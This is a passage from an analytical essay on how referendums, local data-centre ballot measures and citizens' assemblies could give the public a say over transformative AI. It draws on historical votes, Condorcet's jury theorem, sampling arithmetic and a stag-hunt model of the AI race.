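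The choice of proposals probably matters more, as it does in polls. On 23 September 1990, the Swiss voted on two proposals about nuclear power. Only 47.1 per cent supported phasing it out, but 54.5 per cent supported a ten-year moratorium on new plants. If the phase-out had been the only proposal, its defeat would have looked like approval of nuclear power. A radical proposal can also help a moderate one. According to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums, the electricity industry opposed a draft revision of the atomic energy law, but came to see it as reasonable beside an initiative that went much further. The revision won 68.9 per cent of the vote on a turnout of 37.6 per cent.

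Voting rules can exclude the people with the most at stake. On 1 February 1959, Swiss men voted on whether women should be able to vote in national elections, and two thirds of them voted no. Men did not approve the change until 1971. Referendums now exclude fewer adults, but they still leave out children, most resident foreigners and people in other countries.

A turnout threshold can make staying at home more effective than voting against a proposal. In October 2008, 91.4 per cent of voters in a Lithuanian referendum chose to keep the Ignalina nuclear plant running. The result did not count, because the law required half of registered voters to take part and only 48.4 per cent did. If about 42,000 more people had turned out to vote *no*, turnout would have met the requirement and the proposal would have passed.

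Even a valid yes might have changed little, since Lithuania had already promised to close the plant when it joined the European Union. Many referendums are legally only advisory, but they may still be very hard for politicians to ignore, as British ministers found after the 2016 vote to leave the EU.

### A vote on a finished power station

The table gives the results of five votes on technology.

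| Date and place | Proposal | Yes | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 1978, Austria | Allow nuclear power and start up the Zwentendorf plant | 49.5% | 64.1% |
| 27 November 2005, Switzerland | Keep genetically modified crops and animals out of farming for five years | 55.7% | 42.2% |
| 7 March 2021, Switzerland | Let licensed companies issue electronic identities | 35.6% | 51.3% |
| 18 June 2023, Geneva | Add a right to digital integrity to the canton's constitution | 94.2% | Under half |
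| 28 September 2025, Switzerland | Have the state issue electronic identities | 50.4% | 49.6% |

The Zwentendorf nuclear plant was almost ready to run and had cost $425 million by the time Austrians voted on it, according to *Kreisky may quit over atom poll* in New Zealand's *The Press*. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, the trade unions and the employers all wanted to open it. Kreisky's Social Democrats had a majority of three in parliament, but he did not want them to bear the responsibility alone. *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, from Austria's museum of contemporary history (hdgö), recounts that he tried to win over individual members of the conservative People's Party and called the referendum when that failed.

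The People's Party then turned against nuclear power "overnight", and campaigned harder after Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost. *The nuclear power referendum in Austria* (Pelinka, 1983) describes how the campaign indirectly became a fight between government and opposition. Conservatives who had nothing against reactors could vote no in the hope of getting rid of Kreisky. The referendum question also combined two issues, since the bill, listed on parliament's agenda for late June (Nationalrat, 1978), covered both the peaceful use of nuclear energy in Austria and the opening of this plant. Voters who accepted nuclear power but distrusted the site could only vote for both or against both.

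The no side won by 30,068 votes out of nearly 3.2 million. If 15,035 no voters had voted yes, the reactor would have started. Many things could have decided a vote this close. Supporters of nuclear power blamed Kreisky's hint, which they thought had brought out his opponents while his own voters stayed at home. The anti-nuclear group PLAGE disputes this. It cites a survey in which opponents of the plant were more likely than supporters to abstain, mostly because they were Social Democrats who did not want to defy their party. If they behaved the same way in 1978, the no side also lost votes to party loyalty.

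Kreisky did not resign. In December parliament banned nuclear power, and the following May the Social Democrats won 51 per cent of the vote, the best result in their history. Austrians had rejected the plant but kept the government that wanted it, which a general election alone would not have let them do. This is the Austrian case's best evidence for putting a single issue to a separate vote, even though party politics also influenced the referendum.

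Kreisky and his successors kept looking for ways to open the plant until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Austrians have since come to regard opposition to nuclear power as part of their national identity, according to *The rejection of nuclear energy in Austria*. They could have changed their minds after the no vote, because the plant was still standing. A yes vote would have been harder to reverse, because later voters could have closed the reactor but not got rid of its waste. A country that voted against transformative AI could also change its mind later, but only if other countries had not advanced so far that it no longer had a free choice.

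### Swiss votes on crops and digital identity

The Swiss government and parliament opposed the 2005 initiative for a five-year moratorium on genetically modified crops, but every canton voted for it. The time limit let people vote for caution without committing themselves permanently. A national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no particular danger to health or the environment from such crops, yet parliament has repeatedly extended the moratorium, most recently to the end of 2030.

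In 2005, Swiss voters approved a moratorium on growing genetically modified crops for only five years, but parliament has since extended it to 25. Parliamentarians can answer that 50,000 citizens could have forced a vote on any of the extensions, and this never happened. That is better evidence of consent than a legislature's silence about AI companies, because citizens had an easy and well-known way to object. But this evidence depends on someone being willing to collect the signatures, and seed companies had little to gain from challenging the moratorium in so small a market.

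The votes on electronic identity show how a referendum can improve a law. Under the 2021 proposal, state-licensed private companies would have issued the credentials people use to prove their identity online. Opponents objected mainly to the companies' role. Within days of the law's defeat, members of all the main parties in parliament asked for a state-run version. The government designed one that is voluntary and free and keeps the data on the user's phone.

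In 2025 the new electronic identity law passed by about 21,000 votes. The redesign raised the yes vote by almost 15 percentage points, but nearly half of voters still said no. Some of them presumably disliked any electronic identity, and others may have distrusted the state as much as they had distrusted the companies. The 2021 result alone did not show how many voters held each view. A no vote shows that people reject a proposal but not what they would accept instead, and it took four and a half years to find an acceptable alternative.

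Geneva's vote was much less close, with 94 per cent in favour. The new article protects people against abusive processing of their data, and includes a right to security online, a right to be forgotten and a right to an offline life. Neuchâtel added a similar right in 2024, with 91.5 per cent in favour. Few people oppose digital integrity, just as few told American pollsters that keeping AI under human control was unimportant. People disagree more about the cases that the article leaves to legislators and judges, such as whether a benefits office may close its counter and take claims only online. The vote gives legislators and judges authority to protect digital integrity, but little guidance on what to do when protecting it is expensive.

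### Data centres on the ballot

No country has held a national referendum on whether to build or release transformative AI. The closest equivalents are local votes on data centres in the United States. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, which already had a data centre project that Trump supported, backed limits by about two to one. In *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*, Katzenberger (2026) describes the vote as the first of its kind. After Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, campaigners in several states turned to ballot measures to seek limits.

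On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorts them by type:

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, for example on large centres only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
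| Voter approval for certain large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezoning that would have allowed data centres | 4 | Defeated |
| Permission for data centres on a particular site | 1 | Defeated |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Defeated |
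| Review of large industrial projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Defeated |

Voters who wanted to limit data centres had to vote yes on some measures and no on others. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) separates the two kinds of measure to check whether people are choosing to restrict data centres or just voting no. Bonatesta reports Ballotpedia figures showing that the side favouring limits won 27 of the 28 measures where it needed a yes and all 13 where it needed a no. It is therefore unlikely that voters were confused or were rejecting whatever the ballot offered.

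Nine of the 41 measures put to voters that night were advisory, so officials may ignore them, and the zoning rules and financial guarantees set conditions for data centres without banning them. Some accounts overstate the results. For example, Mahoney (2026) writes in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that voters everywhere except Harwood banned construction or halted all planned facilities. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, including four in the city of Wilmington.

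Two of the measures committed towns to more referendums. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would cover more than 50 acres or use more than 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. This comes close to L4 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale of Democracy Levels. At L4, the public makes binding decisions through a process that starts automatically. No AI company has accepted such a rule for its models.

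### Harwood and Clarksville

In Harwood, a town of fewer than a thousand people near Fargo, 325 of the 430 voters rejected a measure that would have required an independent review of the technical information on a large project, at least one public hearing, and written findings based on "substantial" evidence. The vote was about procedure, although Rogelberg (2026), in *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'*, and other reporters described it as a vote in favour of data centres. The measure would not have affected the data centre that Applied Digital was already building there (Greenwood 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The mayor, Blake Hankey, said that it could have affected other businesses and that a town of Harwood's size could not easily afford it.

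The residents behind the measure wanted more say because they had been given little over the existing project. Hankey signed a non-disclosure agreement with Applied Digital in July 2025. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign, said residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction started that September. The company replied that it holds town halls and one-on-one meetings well beyond what the law requires.

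Swartz also complained that someone had rewritten the ballot summary to make the measure sound more burdensome. He told a reporter that he would probably have voted no himself if he had read only the summary (Minot Daily News, *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026). The local chamber of commerce had helped pay for leaflets against the measure. The summary and leaflets may have mattered, but they are unlikely to fully explain a three-to-one margin, and Hankey's worry about the cost was reasonable for such a small town.

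Clarksville, Arkansas, was a clearer success for developers. On 1 December its voters approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The city council had passed two ordinances on the bonds in July, and residents forced a vote by collecting 425 signatures against each. Building had begun months before the vote. Arkansas Advocate's *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (2026) reported that residents knew little about the project in July. The ballot concerned the financing, not whether the company could build (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

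Counting Clarksville's two measures, the side favouring limits had won 46 of 49 votes in 2026. Hollis, Maine, was due to vote on a 180-day moratorium on 8 December, and Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban on large data centres on 15 December. Developers in Mandan had not yet started building, so its voters could still decide whether the project should go ahead.

### How far the votes were about AI

People had many reasons to vote against a data centre. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida whom Mahoney interviewed, said that voters almost always brought up their utility bills. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reports that 88 per cent voted for a citywide ban in Monterey Park, California, which its supporters presented as a way to protect air, drinking water, public health and electricity rates. *Data centers were on the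 ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists the rapid growth of AI infrastructure as one of voters' concerns, along with electricity costs and local control.

One advisory question did mention AI. Voters in Joliet, Illinois, were asked whether their council should approve data centres "to power artificial intelligence technology", and nearly 80 per cent said no. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) also reports results from four other Illinois townships, where the question was about data centres in general and between 74 and 83 per cent said no. The similar results suggest that mentioning AI made little difference, although Joliet may differ from the townships in other ways. Voters may also have already associated data centres with AI.

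These places were not a random sample of the country. Citizens' petitions started more than half of the measures, so votes tended to happen where opponents had organised. National surveys also find majorities against new data centres nearby, but by Mahoney's count the majority in these measures was larger, with 77 per cent of voters rejecting data centres.

A woman who uses ChatGPT every day might vote to ban a data centre because she lives next to the site, while a neighbour who fears superintelligence might vote for it because it will pay for a school. The results give a council good authority to refuse a building, but they are not a guide for Congress on what to do about the models that run inside it. They do show that voters will make binding decisions about AI's infrastructure when asked, even where officials and business groups want the opposite.

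### When a crowd is right

Some defenders of referendums argue that voters are collectively wise as well as entitled to decide. They rely mainly on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that a question has a right answer and that each voter, judging independently, has the same better-than-even chance of finding it. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

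Three voters are enough to see why. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 1,001 voters who are each right only 51 per cent of the time, one adds up the chances of 501 right votes, 502, and so on:

Σ (k = 501 to 1,001) C(1001, k) × 0.51ᵏ × 0.49¹⁰⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.74

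Here C(1001, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. If each voter is only slightly more likely to be right than a coin toss, the majority is right 74 per cent of the time with 1,001 voters and about 98 per cent of the time with 10,001.

If each of the 1,001 voters is instead right 49 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 26 per cent of the time, and adding more voters lowers that figure further. So the theorem helps only if voters are more likely to be right than wrong. On a new technology, they could easily be more likely to be wrong. If the harm from an AI system is slow and hard to see while its benefits appear at once, most people may underestimate the harm.

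Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose that 101 of the 1,001 voters follow the same commentator, who is also right 51 per cent of the time, while the other 900 judge for themselves as before. Each voter is as reliable as before, but the majority's reliability falls from 74 to 51 per cent. The 900 independent voters give the right answer an average lead of only 18 votes, so the commentator's 101 followers almost always decide the result. A larger electorate does not help if a tenth of it still follows one person.

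Shared evidence does similar damage even when voters don't follow one another. If all voters read the same safety report and the report is wrong, they will err in the same direction. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann showed in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013) that in such cases, as the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches, at best, the probability that the shared evidence isn't misleading, rather than certainty. Much of the public evidence about frontier AI comes from a few companies, so a million voters may have little more evidence than a hundred.

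AI itself may weaken independence further. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) argues that AI makes citizens' initiatives cheaper and more frequent, because it can draft the law, help gather signatures and tailor the arguments to each voter. He regards such initiatives as a safety valve for democracy, but he also imagines a European country in 2029 where thousands of invented mothers and soldiers argue for a proposal online until everyone seems to support it. A voter who takes these characters for her neighbours mistakes one campaign for many independent opinions. Altman's recommended safeguards include watermarks on AI-generated content and independent audits of algorithms.

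The theorem also applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether an electronic identity system leaks data. How much noise a town should put up with in return for tax revenue has no right answer, so a majority vote on it has to get its authority from people's equal right to decide.

### What voters know and who pays to tell them

The theorem cannot show how often actual voters are right. A voter has little reason to study a proposal, because her vote will almost certainly not decide the result, but she may not need to study it. For *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 California voters about five rival measures on car insurance. Voters who knew little about the measures voted much like the best-informed voters if they knew which ones the insurance industry supported, and quite differently if they did not.

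Voters can use an interest group's position as a shortcut when they know what that position is and what the group stands to gain. This would work fairly well in a referendum on a data centre, but less well in one on a frontier model law, because AI companies disagree with one another about regulation. A voter who learned that one company supported a licensing law could not tell whether the law was strict or merely suited that company.

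Regular referendums may also teach people about politics. Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer found in *Are Voters Better Informed When They Have a Larger Say in Politics?* (2004) that Swiss people in cantons with more direct democracy knew more about politics. Nicholas Seabrook and colleagues looked for a similar effect in American states in *Do Ballot Initiatives Increase General Political Knowledge?* (2015) and did not find one. The Swiss result may partly reflect other differences between the cantons.

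Campaign spending can determine what voters hear. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a California measure they had written to avoid treating their drivers as employees. Their opponents spent about a tenth as much, and the measure passed with almost 59 per cent of the vote. The measure also requires a seven-eighths vote in each house of the legislature for most amendments. An AI company could use a ballot measure in the same way to write its own rules and make them very hard to change.

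Rich campaigns don't always win. In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), Elisabeth Gerber studied ballot measures in several American states and found that business groups were much better at blocking measures than at passing them. Supporters of the Zwentendorf nuclear plant included the government, the unions and the employers, and they lost. If Gerber's finding holds for AI, companies' spending will help them more when voters are asked to restrict AI than when voters are asked to permit it, because companies that oppose a restriction need only a no vote. Whoever chooses which question to ask therefore gives one side that advantage.

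Ballot wording is another way to influence voters, as Swartz alleged in Harwood. *When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?* (Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan, 2015) reports a survey experiment that varied the descriptions of real measures. The descriptions changed many people's votes, but had much less effect when people also saw who supported and opposed the measure. Wording is therefore likely to matter most in a small local vote that nobody has campaigned on.

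Defenders of referendums reply that legislators are no less vulnerable to these problems. Lobbyists spend money to influence them too, ministers choose what they vote on, and few have read the AI bills in front of them. Legislators also do not judge independently. If each of 101 legislators is right 55 per cent of the time and they all judge independently, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. But if 60 of them follow a party leader who is also right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 55 per cent of the time. Anyone who rejects referendums because voters follow party cues therefore has to explain why this is less of a problem when legislators do the same.

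This reply works well against the claim that voters are uniquely ignorant or easy to manipulate, but less well against objections to the yes-or-no vote itself. A legislative committee can question a company's engineers and amend the bill the next day. The Swiss had to reject a whole law on electronic identity to get rid of one feature, then wait four and a half years for another vote. AI would change enormously in that time. Governments can find some of the faults in a proposal earlier by having a citizens' assembly study it, and even help write the question, before the public votes.

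## Citizens' assemblies and mass consultations

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot, usually between a few dozen and a few hundred, who have days to study a question and can write the answer themselves. Members then make recommendations to a government or, much more rarely, decide the matter. In a referendum, by contrast, everyone can vote but almost nobody can change the proposal. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext's *AI governance*.

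### How an assembly works

Belgium's government held an assembly on AI in early 2024, while it chaired the Council of the European Union. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) reports in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* that the organisers drew 16,200 names at random from a database of three million residents and posted each person an invitation. Half of the letters went to people in poorer circumstances, who are less likely to accept, and a third went to people aged 16 to 24. The organisers then drew 60 members from the 1,170 people who signed up, roughly matching the population by language, region, age, sex and social background.

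The 60 members met in Brussels for three weekends, and only three dropped out. Each member received 320 euros, and the organisers provided childcare and interpreters. On the first weekend, members tried out 15 uses of AI and put questions to experts. On the second, they discussed themes they had chosen, such as work and defence. On the third, experts commented on the members' draft, and the members voted on each part.

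Organisers usually ask assembly members to consider everyone's good. Members use their own judgment and do not face re-election. They are therefore closest to Burkean trustees in Rehfeld's table, though they do not claim to be wiser than anyone else and nobody chose them for their convictions. If they adopt what the experts tell them, they are closer to Rehfeld's civil servants, who pursue everyone's good by relying on someone else's judgment.

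### What 150 people can represent

Suppose that organisers draw 150 people purely at random and everyone accepts. If half of the population holds some view, the share of the assembly that holds it will fall within this distance of 50 per cent in about 19 draws out of 20:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 150) ≈ 0.08

The assembly's share will therefore usually be between 42 and 58 per cent. That is accurate enough to identify a large majority but not to settle a close question. If 55 per cent of the population holds a view, a majority of the 150 members will hold it only about 87 per cent of the time.

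Small groups are more of a problem. A group that makes up 2 per cent of the population will have three members on average, but the chance that it has none is:

0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

With 60 members, as in Belgium, that chance rises to 30 per cent, and the margin grows from 8 points to about 13. Organisers can reserve places for small groups, but this does not always work. The Belgian organisers wanted two members from the country's German-speaking community and sent 200 extra letters there, yet their breakdown of the final 60 lists only Dutch and French speakers.

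All these figures assume everyone invited accepts, but in Belgium only 7 per cent signed up. Suppose half the population is keen on AI, and 8 per cent of keen people accept an invitation, compared with 4 per cent of the others. If 10,000 invitations go out evenly, 400 keen people and 200 others sign up, so two thirds of the pool is keen. A random draw of 150 from that pool will contain about 100 keen members instead of 75. This error of 17 points is twice the sampling margin, and a larger assembly would not reduce it.

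Quotas can correct such errors only for characteristics that organisers measure. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that the centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held in November 2025. The centre sent a questionnaire to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 who answered, 177 offered to attend for four days. These volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a degree and less likely to be on the political right. People who placed themselves well to the right made up 11 per cent of all respondents but only 7 per cent of volunteers. The organisers weighted the final draw of 40 people, which raised this share to 8 per cent.

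Nobody knows how the 6,266 people who never replied differ from those who did. The organisers suspect that the subject put off people who felt they knew little about AI. They asked respondents how they felt about AI but did not use the answers to balance the assembly, although attitudes to AI may matter more on this subject than age or sex.

### What the assemblies on AI asked for

The Belgian panel produced nine key messages. Members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, people to keep control of AI systems, and services to keep human contact. They warned that a few companies held too much power over AI's development, and suggested a tax on robots to pay for retraining. They wrote that "the job is not finished" and asked politicians to follow up.

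The foreign ministry promised to pass the messages on to politicians. But the EU's institutions had already agreed on the AI Act, their main AI law, in December 2023, more than two months before the panel first met. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed all three weekends and conclude from this in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the organisers never meant the results to serve a concrete policy objective.

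The Swiss assembly's 20 proposals were more specific and included a federal AI office, a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. Members also wanted everyone to be free not to use AI. The organisers, who were academics, promised to publicise the proposals and explore how to bring them into later debates, but no government had agreed in advance to respond.

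Both assemblies discussed how people should live with AI, but the organisers did not ask them whether anyone should build transformative AI. In other countries, such assemblies have been recommended but not held. An Irish parliamentary committee called for one on AI in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*, and again in June 2026. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice-chair, whose party was in government, urged ministers to act. In Britain, a report from the University of Edinburgh recommends a permanent assembly on AI and society.

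### What governments do with the recommendations

Ireland has the best record of acting on assemblies' recommendations. Its Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014, one-third of them politicians, recommended same-sex marriage, and 62 per cent of voters approved it in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended wider access to abortion, with 64 per cent of members in favour of allowing it without restriction as to reason. In 2018, 66 per cent of voters chose to lift the constitutional ban. Campaigners had worked for both changes for years, so the assemblies may have done more to convince politicians that a vote was safe than to change voters' minds.

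Irish voters have not always agreed with the assemblies. On the day they approved same-sex marriage, 73 per cent of them rejected a lower minimum age for presidents, which the convention had also recommended. In March 2024 they rejected two amendments on family and care that followed from an assembly on gender equality, perhaps partly because the government had weakened the assembly's wording. Members wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, while ministers proposed only that it should "strive" to do so.

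France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had 150 members, who met for seven sessions in 2019 and 2020 and made 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to send them "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulation. He then rejected three, including a tax on dividends, and ministers and parliament weakened many others. The environmental news site Reporterre counted about 10 per cent adopted unchanged by March 2021, while the government counted far more by including partial adoption. The members gave the government an average grade of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken up their proposals. A planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place, because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

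The Irish and French assemblies differed mainly in who made the final decision. Ireland's constitution can change only by referendum, so once the government accepted a recommendation to change it, voters decided. In France, the president and parliament kept the power to decide, and Macron's promise had no legal force. The assemblies on AI had even weaker backing, because nobody had promised to carry out what they recommended.

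### Plans for a wider say

In August 2026, Landemore proposed a three-tier consultation on AI. She would prefer in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible but fears there is too little time to hold them. Landemore, Sorota and Tang had urged such assemblies in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023).

The first tier would therefore use the AI companies' own products. Chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and what it should never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution for AI within months. Anthropic tried something similar on a smaller scale in 2025, when an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a week. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with one another online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct it. In the third, local and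 national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would send their results to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

The constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many governments violate, though doing so still damages their reputation to some extent. She concedes that a text based on chatbot users would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected this. That is only partly reassuring, since American women did not gain a national right to vote until more than 130 years after their constitution came into force. The later tiers are meant to make the correction much faster, but Landemore thinks there may not be time for them.

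*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes an American body with more immediate power. A council of 100 people, chosen by lot for two years, would train for three months and then select three constitutions for AI models. AI companies, research organisations and anyone who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit candidate constitutions, which the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, would analyse. A company could ignore the council's choice, but its models would not qualify for federal contracts that required one of the three.

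This could influence how the industry's models behave without a ban or a new regulator, but not whether companies build them. The two-year term is a weakness. If 7 per cent of people sign up for three weekends, far fewer will sign up for two years, and those who do will be even less typical. Compulsory service, as on a jury, would solve that problem but demand a lot of people. Companies would also have two years to lobby 100 people whose votes could be worth billions of dollars to them.

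The Citizens' Track is a campaign to connect local discussions with the United Nations' talks on AI. It wants communities to hold their own assemblies and the UN to take up the results. According to MLex's *AI rules need public input to avoid legitimacy crisis* (2026), supporters launched the campaign in Geneva on 7 July 2026, alongside the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. More than 3,000 people attended the dialogue, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In September the campaign was running workshops to design a kit for these assemblies, according to the Citizens' Track on AI.

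Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, warns that without public participation, AI governance will "lack legitimacy and risk public backlash". These are separate dangers, because a well-publicised assembly that nobody heeds might prevent a backlash for a while but would only make governance look more legitimate. The Citizens' Track has no power over governments, so its influence will depend on whether delegations choose to use what the communities send them.

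### The stag hunt

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) call for a global assembly to help slow the race between AI companies and between countries. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. Landemore and Tang wrote 11 days after Amodei called for slower progress, and argued that the companies cannot simply agree to slow down. American companies fear being overtaken by one another, and Washington and Beijing each fear that restraint would help the other. American companies also use the fear of China as their main argument against binding rules.

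Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a game based on a parable by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If one leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. In the AI race, the stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

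Numbers make the logic clearer. Suppose that two companies each value the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 3 | 2 |

The company does best by slowing down if its rival slows down and racing if its rival races. If the rival slows down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so the company should slow down if p is more than two thirds. If it has nine rivals and slowing down is worth nothing when any of them races, it needs to be about 96 per cent sure that each will slow down, assuming that they decide independently.

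Force is unnecessary in such a game because everyone already wants the same outcome. The players need assurance, which Landemore and Tang say requires verification and a witness all sides believe. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could do some of the verifying. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival government has little reason to trust the result. Landemore and Tang want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

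The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the company would do better to race no matter what its rival did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and no witness could help unless someone also penalised the racers. A government that fears losing control of its own AI has reason to see a stag hunt, while one that expects a decisive military advantage and thinks the danger is small may see a prisoner's dilemma.

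The assembly would also have to be credible to both the American and Chinese governments. A purely random draw of 150 people worldwide would include about 26 from China and 6 from the United States, and there is a better than one in four chance that it would include nobody from Britain. American officials might doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely and still go home safely. Secret ballots would help only a little, because the discussions matter as much as the votes.

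Ordinary people also could not check for themselves whether a company is secretly training a model. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends asking assemblies what society values and how much risk it will bear, questions that members can answer without diagnosing a technical incident. A global assembly could similarly say how much risk is acceptable and leave inspectors to report whether companies stay within that limit, though governments would still have to let the inspectors in.

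### Who chooses the experts

Members of an assembly on AI learn much of what they know about it from speakers the organisers invite. Petit and Oleart found that the more than 40 experts at the Belgian panel came largely from universities, consultancies and business, and none came from trade unions or digital rights groups. When members were more critical of AI than the organisers expected, the organisers changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" the members' view.

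Over the three weekends, the members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. They may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, but because the organisers had intervened, nobody can tell how much of the change came from learning rather than from the choice of speakers.

The Swiss assembly raises a similar doubt. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center helped organise it and also gave its main introduction to AI. One of the resulting proposals asks for lasting funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. The rating shows they felt fairly treated, but members could not easily have noticed if an argument had been left out.

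Petit and Oleart think the Belgian panel mostly reproduced policies that suit large technology companies. In the panel's defence, members picked their own themes and an oversight committee followed the process. Petit and Oleart could also observe only the French-speaking working groups, and some of the results do not fit their account. The members called the dominance of a few companies a danger to democracy and, according to an announcement on Press Club Brussels, raised concerns about deepfakes and the environment that EU policy did not sufficiently address. Petit and Oleart's criticism of the question is more persuasive, because the organisers asked how AI should develop in Europe, which left members little room to answer that it should not.

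Organisers could let opposing camps each choose half of the speakers, as each side in a trial calls its own witnesses. They could also run two assemblies with different speakers and compare the results. But with 60 members in each, the results could differ by up to 18 percentage points by chance, so the comparison would reveal the speakers' influence only if it were large.

### Lafont's objection

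In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that an assembly with the power to decide would require everyone else to defer to it blindly. Petit and Oleart quote her conclusion that "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." Her objection would apply even if the experts were perfectly balanced.

The members of an assembly start out with roughly the public's opinions, which is why assemblies seem to represent the public. Deliberation is meant to let members change their minds, and once they do, they no longer hold the opinions of people who did not take part. In Belgium, the members ended up trusting AI much more than they had at the start, while other Belgians had not gone through the same deliberation. If the panel had then made a binding decision, other citizens would have had to obey it even though it rested on a view they did not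 share and had not heard argued, and they could not have voted out the people who made it.

One reply is that assemblies usually only advise. Maarten Demarsin, one of the Belgian organisers, told Democracy Technologies that the aim "is not to replace the role of legislators". Lafont accepts advisory assemblies and thinks they can show the public what it might conclude after more thought. But their advice is easy to ignore, as the Belgian and French members found.

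Ireland offers a better answer, because voters there made the final decision after a campaign in which they could examine the assembly's reasons. Some of them probably trusted the assembly without studying the issue, but they chose to do so. In 2004, a citizens' assembly in British Columbia proposed a new voting system. Fred Cutler and colleagues found that voters who knew more about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal, which won almost 58 per cent of the vote in 2005, just short of the 60 per cent required.

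Defenders of assemblies also point out that people already defer to ministers and AI executives, who have more to gain from the decision than someone drawn by lot. This is a good reason to prefer an assembly to a company's board, but a weaker one to prefer it to a legislature, whose members voters can remove. Frazier's council could partly meet Lafont's objection if Congress set it up by law and could abolish it. A global assembly that set the pace of AI could not meet it, because there is no world electorate to confirm or overturn its decisions. Landemore and Tang's proposal is therefore easier to defend if the assembly acts as a witness than if it decides.

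### Consultations run by AI

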